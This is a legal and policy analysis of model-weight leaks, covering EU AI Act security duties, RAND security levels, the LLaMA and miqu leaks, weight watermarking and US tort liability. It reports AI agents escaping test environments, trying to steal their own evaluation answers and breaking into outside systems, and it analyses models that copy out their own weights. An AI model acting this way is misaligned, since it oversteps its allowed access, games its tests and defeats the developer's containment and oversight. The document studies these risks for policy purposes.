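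The exemption could matter earlier, during training. A half-trained model is often weaker than the best one available for download, so Commitment 6 might not yet apply to it. The commitment would start to apply on the day the new model became more capable than the public one, and the developer might not notice until its next round of tests. A developer that started building secure storage only on that day would not have it ready in time.

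Both clauses limit only Commitment 6, and a developer that publishes its weights on purpose gets the same relief. The commitments on assessing risks and reporting incidents still apply, as does Article 55(1)(d), which contains no such exceptions. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If B dismantled its security after A's leak, it would have to persuade the AI Office that very little protection had become "adequate".

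### Signatories and fines

The code is voluntary. The signatories the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office by other means that its protection is adequate.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A start-up with hardly any sales could still be fined up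 to €15 million. Victims of a leak get none of this money and would have to sue, perhaps under the EU's product liability directive.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". If a court adopts the outcome reading of the trigger, the careful developer in Case A might technically have placed a model on the market, but the Commission still could not fine the developer without showing intent or negligence.

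Obstructing an investigation is a separate offense. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company for withholding information it has asked for, misleading it or preventing it from evaluating a model. That matters for leaks because much of the evidence is inside the company.

### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first enforcement effort concerns incidents in which no weights are known to have left the developers' control. The two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations during a test. In September, Google reported that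 a Gemini model had also accessed three companies' systems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes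 loom*).

The companies' best defense is probably Article 2(8). Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, quotes it as excluding "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting the agent into service.

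An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison does little to support the Commission's position, because the EU's rules on modified organisms leave such escapes to a separate law on contained use, and the AI Act has no such companion law. The official's test also resembles the outcome reading, and nothing in the definition of placing on the market supports it.

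The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption is also limited to work done before a model is on the market. One of the OpenAI models was Sol, which The Next Web called the company's flagship. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, but if European customers could already use an earlier product of the same pre-training run, the Commission's broad idea of a "model" would weaken the defense considerably.

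According to Apollo Research, a case can be made that the Act starts to apply once a developer deploys a system internally, which would further limit the exemption to work done before that point. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that staff already use for ordinary tasks but not one that has only run in tests.

How the Commission and the courts resolve this will affect leaks too. If the exemption in Article 2(8) covers a model that breaks out of a test, it probably also covers weights stolen from the test servers, and Article 55 would then do little to protect a wholly new model before launch. Under the official's test, the Act would apply to a stolen model only after someone had used it in a way that affected the EU. A developer could reply to both points that it is asking only to know when the rules begin to apply, not for immunity. The Commission's lifecycle view does supply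 a starting point, and it would cover the theft itself.

### The four cases under EU law

The table assumes that the security duty applies before launch, as the Commission believes, and that the developer signed the code.

| Case | Placed on the market? | Security duty | Report within five days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: state thief | No | Met, if the developer planned for the attackers it should have expected | Yes |
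| B: misconfiguration | Probably not for an open folder, probably yes for an upload to a public repository | Probably breached | Yes, if someone copied the weights |
| C: trusted recipient | No, if the recipient was a tester | Depends on how the developer vetted the tester and protected the copy | Probably |
| D: self-exfiltration | No | Depends on how the developer contained the model | Yes |

In Case A the developer is in a stronger position if it wrote down why it chose its Security Goal. If that goal met only the code's minimum and a state then took the weights, the AI Office would ask why the developer had not expected a state attacker. In Case B the same mistake could breach both the security duty and the duty to send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market if the file was uploaded to a public repository, but probably breaches only the security duty if the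 file was left in an open folder.

Case C again depends on the recipient. The Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market, so the developer should have finished its assessment by then. Giving a copy to a tester is different because, under the Blue Guide, transferring a product for testing while it is still at the manufacturing stage does not count as placing it on the market.

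The code deals with Case D more directly than the American laws, because it treats a model that exfiltrates itself as an insider threat and calls for developers to isolate models accordingly. But a model is most likely to try to escape while its developer is testing it, which is when the research exemption is strongest. The developer's duty to contain the model may therefore depend on whether it has signed the voluntary code, unless the Commission wins the argument it has begun with OpenAI and Anthropic.

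## How weights get out and what adequate security means

SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protections, and the EU's AI Act requires "adequate" ones. Both standards, like the fault reading of a release trigger, depend on what a careful developer could have prevented. The two best-known leaks of model weights began with people a developer had trusted with a copy, not with hackers.

### Two leaks by trusted recipients

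Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 as a download for researchers it had approved. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could get it. In a letter to Meta that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that, given the "seemingly minimal protections", Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely (US Senate, 2023). They added that Meta appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment before the release, although wide distribution was a realistic prospect "even if unauthorized".

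The senators came close to the fault reading. They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote of LLaMA's "public release", as if Meta had published the model by being careless about who got it. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. That may explain why Meta was relaxed about the risk, but a company can benefit from a leak it took care to prevent.

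The senators' questions are a good guide to what care would have involved. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against public distribution, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. They also asked for any copyright takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters. A developer can use such notices to show that it did not tacitly approve a leak, but they do little to contain one on BitTorrent, where users' computers pass files directly to each other. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

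In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Some users guessed that the French developer Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company often released models without announcement. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, then blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Although Mensch called it an old model, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most of the tests that users ran, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

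Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, giving miqu to a customer for use would already have been a deployment. LLaMA is harder to classify because Meta shared it for research.

Both leaks became known because someone posted the files publicly. An intelligence service would keep stolen weights to itself. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often weights get out, and probably exaggerate the share of leaks that come from careless recipients.

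### Two near cases in October 2026

Two incidents in October 2026 illustrate the security risks from outsiders and insiders. Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said no weights were exposed. The same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

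Neither incident was a weight leak. The Anthropic one can count in the company's favor, because an intruder who got into its business systems apparently couldn't reach the weights from there. But salary records and internal messages would help a spy work out which employees have access and which might take a bribe. In both cases, the public has only the company's word that the weights are safe. Even the company can rule out a theft only if it has good logs of who read the weights and how much data left its network.

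### Tying a leaked copy to its source

A developer that finds a suspicious file online can compare it with its own weights. Models trained from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they behave alike, so a close match across billions of weights is almost never a coincidence. A copy usually still matches after fine-tuning or quantization, because both tend to change the weights only slightly. Quantization rounds the numbers so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, as the leaker or someone else had done with miqu. A thief can disguise the file by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't affect its behavior, but investigators can often restore the order before comparing.

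The developer can't make this comparison if a gang keeps the file and sells access to the model through a website. It can then only send the model prompts and study the answers. If it trained a fingerprint into the model beforehand, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt that no other model would give, it can test for that. But a thief may remove the fingerprint by fine-tuning, or filter out the reply. General similarity is much weaker evidence, because a rival that distilled the developer's model would have a similar model without ever having the weights.

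The developer can tell which copy leaked only if it marked each recipient's copy differently before handing it over. Mensch described miqu as watermarked, and the mark may have helped Mistral identify the customer.

A simple design shows why such marks can survive a lot of tampering. Suppose the developer moves each weight up or down by a tiny amount ε, following a secret pattern of +1s and −1s unique to each recipient. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by the matching entry in a recipient's pattern, and takes the average. The average is close to ε if that recipient's copy leaked and close to zero otherwise. Rounding and fine-tuning add errors of typical size σ, but over *n* weights these mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about σ/√*n* in the average. With a billion weights, √*n* is about 32,000, so even if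 the tampering changed each weight a thousand times as much as the mark did, the mark would still be about 32 times the remaining error.

That calculation assumes that the tampering is unrelated to the pattern. But two recipients who pool their copies can see where they differ and blur both marks. A mark also shows only which copy leaked, and not who leaked it. If a tester's copy turns up online, the tester may have posted it, or a thief may have taken it from the tester's laptop, and the developer's choice of tester looks very different in those two cases.

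### RAND's five security levels

To decide whether a developer took enough care, a regulator needs some idea of what different precautions achieve. The most widely used scale comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its 2024 report. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights from a developer, sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

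| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, keeping sensitive data internal |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard |
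| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely disconnected network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the size of the weights, which can run to terabytes. If the only connection out of the storage system carries one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

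In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. Even SL5 is no guarantee, since RAND defines it as security that "could *plausibly* be claimed" to stop most such operations. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed widely about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3's measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state that had made the weights a priority. An expert witness could therefore say with some confidence that a developer had neglected the basics, but two honest experts might disagree completely about whether it had done enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

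RAND says it did not write these levels as a legal standard. It links the level a model needs to the model's risks, so the right level is hard to set for an untested model, whose risks nobody has measured. RAND suggests that developers could apply the stronger measures by default to potentially risky models they have not yet assessed. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could use its own lack of test results to justify weak security, much as it could have used that lack to excuse a failure to report a theft under SB 1047.

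Work on SL5, the top level, has continued since 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a detailed standard for data centers, though a working data center that meets it is still some way off. Researchers behind the RAND report have also proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in an essay for IFP, a think tank.

### Where the leading developers stand

The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns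 Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below SL3. All three accounts rely on the *Financial Times* report and its anonymous sources.

The difference between being at SL3 and just below it matters because SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND expects a developer to withstand its own disloyal employees. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company just short of SL3 may be unable to stop a disloyal employee or a spy agency from stealing its weights.

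Developers seldom publish their security level. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI on protecting data centers and weights, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate of where the companies stood. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fall short even of SL2, though developers were likely to scale this back. Developers have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of their defenses would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to compare developers' security until something goes wrong.

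Published promises also change quickly. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. Three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026 alone. If thieves had copied its weights that spring and no one had noticed until the summer, a regulator would have needed the date of the theft to know which promises applied.

### Whether AI has outdated the attacker definitions

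RAND and the EU code both describe attackers partly by their staff and budget. The code's minimum attacker is a team of about ten professionals with €1 million. AI is changing how much an attacker can do with a given budget.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. Unlike an easier network AISI had used in April, this one had no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building it (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute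 had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. One Windows defense was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. On the other hand, AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results.

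The task also differed from stealing weights, because the models had to gain administrative control of the research part of a small network but did not have to move terabytes of data past a monitored connection. Zero Energy resembled a well-run corporate network more than the isolated storage RAND describes at SL4. Other tests suggest that the best-defended systems still resist this kind of attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier of the two models solved none of the "Elite" challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, though it solved 39 percent of the "Hard" ones, up from 17 percent for its predecessor.

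The result shows how quickly a fixed description of an attacker can go out of date, though it doesn't show that $168 buys a frontier model's weights. In April 2026, the first model to complete AISI's easier network did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. By November, a model could complete a much harder network every time. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, and newer models have exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

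Safeguards on commercial models will keep some of this ability from criminals, but probably not for long. Users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models, which trailed the best models on hacking tasks by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that such a rise was coming. He argued that the danger came from old flaws that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than from new methods of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’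 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

If Horne is right, the categories of attacker are still useful, but the budgets and checklists attached to them will not stay reliable for long. Criminals still want money and intelligence services still want secrets, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. RAND's SL3 still means security that stops criminal syndicates, but the measures that achieved this in 2024 may no longer do so. RAND expected its lists to need correcting over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five-level structure when they extended the framework to algorithmic know-how in July 2026.

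A budget is the weakest way to define an attacker. The EU code's €1 million would pay for thousands of runs like the ones against Zero Energy, so the minimum attacker it describes has become far more capable although the text hasn't changed. A company that still plans for ten people working by hand would be preparing for an attacker that hardly exists any more. Regulators could fix this by defining the attacker as a team with the best AI tools it could obtain at the time, and by asking developers to test their security against such tools every few months.

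Developers usually have their strongest model before any attacker does, so they can use it to search their own systems for flaws before attackers can. But the incidents of summer 2026 began with models that were doing security tests, and giving an untested model access to the network that holds the developer's weights is a considerable risk.

### What "reasonable" could mean in the four cases

In Case A, a foreign intelligence service steals the weights from a developer that took every reasonable precaution. A company can't reasonably be required to meet SL5 if nobody can build it. But the reported ratings suggest that real developers are well short of what can be built, and a company at SL3 that loses its weights to a state is not obviously the careful developer of Case A. In 2024, RAND described SL4, which adds protection against most state operations, and considered SL4's main new technology,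 confidential computing, feasible in the near term.

It is fairer to judge the developer by which SL4 measures it could have used for this particular model than by whether its rivals were any better. The developer may offer that comparison as a defense, but like SB 1047's comparison between developers, it proves little if the whole industry is weak. An untested model has no customers, so the developer can keep it in isolated storage without interrupting any service. Such measures would slow its researchers, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company could cut the number of people with access to a few dozen. I expect a court to give the slowdown some weight, but not enough to excuse leaving an unreleased model less protected than a released one.

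A developer whose security fell short might still escape blame if the theft was a top-priority operation that would have defeated SL4 too. But the thieves are unlikely to reveal how much effort they put in, which would make this harder to show if the developer bears the burden of proof, as the Bulgarian tax agency did.

The open folder in Case B fails even SL1, which calls for access controls and for keeping sensitive data internal. But such a mistake doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because competent people sometimes misconfigure things. AISI built Zero Energy with a specialist security firm, and Britain's national cyber agency helped review its architecture, yet the router still had a faulty setting. A better test is whether one person's mistake was enough to expose the weights. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4, and wants software to enforce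 the rules instead of relying on staff to follow them. A developer has a decent defense if its system would normally have blocked the change and encrypted the files so that strangers couldn't use them, but both protections failed at once. It doesn't have that defense if it let a single employee publish the weights with a click.

In Case C, an outside tester posts the weights, a risk that the LLaMA and miqu leaks have made obvious. Reasonable care starts with asking whether the tester needs a copy. Many tests work through an API, and a tester who needs to fine-tune the model can often do so on the developer's servers. If a copy is unavoidable, the developer can vet the people who will handle it, limit their number, require security as good as its own and mark the copy. Marking takes little effort, but it deters leaks only if the recipient knows about the mark and fears the consequences, and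 miqu's watermark did not stop the customer's employee from leaking the model.

In Case D the model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. RAND's examples of insiders are people, but several of its measures against them, such as narrow interfaces to the weights and limits on outgoing data, should work against a model too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already lists weight security among the measures for blocking a misaligned model in internal use. After the incidents of summer 2026, a developer could hardly call an escape unforeseeable. In most of those incidents, Martin reported in September, the models got into real systems by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

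The developer still has to decide how strong the containment should be before it knows what the model can do. Before Astra's release, preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI stepped up its testing of security controls to suit a model of that strength, without waiting for a final answer. A developer that contains a new model only as strongly as the last one is assuming, before tests have shown it, that the new model is no more capable.

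## Civil liability for harm done with leaked weights

A fine for a weight leak goes to the state, so anyone hurt by the leaked model has to sue for compensation. A regulator can often penalize a developer for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed, but a victim must prove an injury and connect it to something the developer did wrong. The victim usually doesn't have to show that the leak was a release, because tort law, under which people sue for injuries, covers careless storage as well as careless sale.

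Under New York's amended RAISE Act, victims must rely on that general law. The New York State Senate's text creates no private right of action, so nobody can sue for a violation of the act, but it preserves people's rights and remedies under existing law. It also leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm. The developer could have argued this without the clause, which doesn't make the argument stronger. The 2025 text had its own test of when a developer is liable for someone else's crime. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that the amendment removed this test. Courts will therefore apply their ordinary rules.

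Suppose that in March a criminal group copies a new model's weights from a badly secured server, before the developer has tested the model. In September the group uses the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypts its files. Doctors can't open a patient's scans, treatment comes too late, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer for negligence in an American court. The family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual and a legal cause of the death, and that the law compensates this kind of damage.

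### The duty to guard something dangerous

The developer will answer that it never dealt with the patient and couldn't control the criminals. The US government and Battelle, a private research institute, made the same argument after someone mailed anthrax to several American addresses in 2001. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, died after inhaling the anthrax. His widow alleged that it had come from the defendants' laboratories. A federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether such a laboratory owes strangers any duty. The Florida court held that it does, and that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials must take reasonable care to prevent their "unauthorized interception and dissemination" (*Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute*, FindLaw).

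That ruling only let the case go ahead, without deciding whether the laboratories had been careless or whether the anthrax was theirs. The government later settled for $2.5 million without admitting fault. Anthrax is also dangerous in anyone's hands, whereas the danger of leaked weights depends on what the model can do, and nobody has measured that for an untested model.

The family may not need the comparison with anthrax. The RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) explains that everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, and that this covers how a developer stores a model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) applies the duty directly to theft. In one of its examples, an insider steals a poorly protected model and kills many people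 with it. Negligence law applies in that case. Products liability, the body of law on defective goods, does not apply because the developer never sold or distributed the model.

The article treats handovers the same way. If a developer gives a copy to a tester without vetting the tester properly, and a malicious employee of the tester steals it, the developer can be liable for the poor vetting. So Case C, the trusted recipient, may lead to damages even though the FRONTIER Act and the state laws exempt access for evaluation from their release triggers. Some developers already take handovers seriously. According to a news report that Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI staff brought a model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security.

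Ramakrishnan wrote or co-wrote much of the work on this question, so the agreement among these sources is weaker support than it looks. No court seems to have ruled on stolen weights yet.

### Proving carelessness

A jury deciding whether the developer was careless will look at what other companies do. If most of the industry takes a precaution, courts treat skipping it as strong evidence of negligence, according to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey. Lawsuits over stolen personal data give some idea of the evidence a jury might see. Fathom, an AI governance organization, says these suits typically allege failures such as missing firewalls, poor encryption and known flaws that the company ignored.

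Following industry practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. A developer at RAND's third security level could likewise be held liable if a jury decides that the fourth was practical.

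A statutory violation can make it easier for the family to prove negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that if a defendant has violated a law designed to protect people from the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

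How much this helps depends on which duty the developer broke:

- **A testing duty** helps very little. Even if a court accepts that the leak was a release, the missing report didn't let the thieves in. The family would have to show that an assessment would have revealed the danger and led the developer to guard the weights better.
- **A general security duty** like SB 1047's adds little, because a rule that requires "reasonable" protections repeats the negligence standard. The family would have to prove unreasonable security either way.
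- **A specific security duty** is the most useful. If the law requires encryption and the developer left the files unencrypted, the family can point to a plain violation. Under the New York and California laws, the specifics are in the developer's own framework, which the statute requires it to follow.

The developer has two decent objections to this use of a framework. The first is that both state laws are mainly about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and this was one death in one hospital. The family can reply that a theft of weights becomes a "critical safety incident" if it results in a single death, so the legislatures had smaller harms in mind too. The second objection is that the family is enforcing the act indirectly when the legislature refused to let it sue directly. Courts differ on this, but I think the family has the stronger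 argument in New York, because the act preserves existing remedies and courts have long accepted statutes as evidence of negligence.

Obeying the statute wouldn't fully protect the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

### Connecting the model to the attack

Factual cause may be the hardest element for the family to prove. The family has to show that the gang used this model, that the attack would have failed without it, and that better security would have kept the model from the gang.

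Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that nobody monitors a private copy, so the victim of an attack may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Unless police seize the gang's computers and find the weights, the family may have little evidence beyond the timing of the attack and the style of the code.

Even a seized copy doesn't prove that the theft made the attack possible, because the gang might have succeeded with a model that anyone can download. Such models are only months behind the best ones at hacking. An attack in April would probably have needed the stolen model. That is less certain for an attack in September, and two years later the developer could argue convincingly that the theft made no difference. The developer's exposure to claims like this one therefore shrinks as public models improve, even though the stolen copy remains just as dangerous.

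Whether better security would have stopped the thieves is easier to investigate, since it depends on access logs and ordinary security work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that AI makes this kind of causal link hard to prove. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil reasons that a victim who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, and that the model's inner workings are too opaque for that. This argument is good for models that malfunction but much weaker for thefts, because investigators can find out who had access to the weights without understanding how the model works.

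Courts also relax the rules for proving causation when a defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan's article gives the example of a ship's captain who chose not to search for a crewman last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, yet the court awarded full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning could help the family show that weak security let the thieves in, but it wouldn't help much in showing whose model they used.

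### When a crime breaks the chain

The developer will argue that the gang alone caused the death, because its attack was a deliberate crime. Courts call such an event an intervening cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the defendant only if the crime was unforeseeable.

A more specific rule applies to people whose job was to guard against the crime. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a criminal act doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that act was one of the things that made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's door open can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Model weights need securing because thieves may take them and use them to hurt people, so a theft followed by an attack is what the precautions were meant to prevent.

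Courts don't always follow this logic in cases about guns. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), some boys took a pistol from an unlocked truck in Montana, and one of them shot another dead. The state's supreme court held that a gun owner owes the public a duty to store a gun safely, but still rejected the claim because it found the chain of events unforeseeable. In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), a woman sued the parents of a man who had shot her with their gun. North Carolina's highest court ruled for the parents, and wrote that "mere possession of a legal yet dangerous instrumentality does not create automatic liability".

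Ramakrishnan cites the anthrax case for the view that courts often allow claims over stolen dangerous items, at least when the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. The hospital case fits the first condition fairly well, because ransomware gangs regularly attack hospitals and AI companies warn that criminals could use their models for hacking. The case fits the second condition less well, because a single death isn't the mass harm that people fear from anthrax. A court could also be less willing to hold the developer liable if many steps separated the leak from the harm, for example if the thieves sold the weights to a second gang, which retrained the model and rented it to a third.

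The developer of an untested model can also argue that it couldn't foresee the attack because it didn't know the model could hack. Abungu (2026) offers a possible answer in an article on foreseeability in AI cases. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, Abungu argues, so courts should relax the foreseeability requirement in the victim's favor when those choices make surprises more likely. The same reasoning applies to a developer that postpones its tests, especially if its previous model was already good at hacking.

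Case D, in which the model copies itself out, involves no human thief. California has passed a law that stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. Ramakrishnan proposes going further, arguing that if a model behaves in a way that would be a serious crime for a person, courts should let a jury infer negligence from the behavior alone. A clear example would be a model that broke out of its developer's systems and attacked a hospital.

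### What victims can recover, and from whom

American courts readily compensate death, bodily injury and property damage, but they are much more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses caused by a stranger. The family's claim is therefore the simplest. The hospital has a doubtful claim for lost income, investigators' fees and perhaps a ransom, though it could argue that the encrypted files were damaged property.

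The developer will also argue that others share the blame. Responsibility can be divided among several companies, as Axios explains in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Here it could also fall on the gang, the hospital that left its computers unpatched, and perhaps the cloud company that rented the gang its chips. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $5 million and assigns 70 percent of the blame to the gang, 10 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to the developer. Under a rule that limits each defendant to its own share, the developer pays $1 million, and the family will probably never collect the gang's $3.5 million. Some courts instead make a defendant pay the criminal's share too if it failed to guard against the specific crime that occurred. Which rule applies varies by state and can matter more to the family than anything in an AI statute.

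### Strict liability for stolen models

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. Most American proposals rely on an existing doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the doctrine should cover frontier AI because it is uncommon and can create large risks for others even when developers are careful. According to the announcement of a talk at Harvard (2026), Weil's wider plan adds compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

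The doctrine seems to suit Case A, where a state steals the weights from a developer that did everything right. The victims cannot recover damages in negligence, even though the developer created the risk and hoped to profit from it. Some proposals would make developers strictly liable specifically for the misuse of exfiltrated models.

Other proposals fit theft badly. Porcaro (2026), writing after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, suggests in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the company hosting a model and the person using it might share strict liability for harm from testing or using it. In the hospital case, the user is the gang and the host is whoever rented it the chips, so the developer is neither. Porcaro also concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data.

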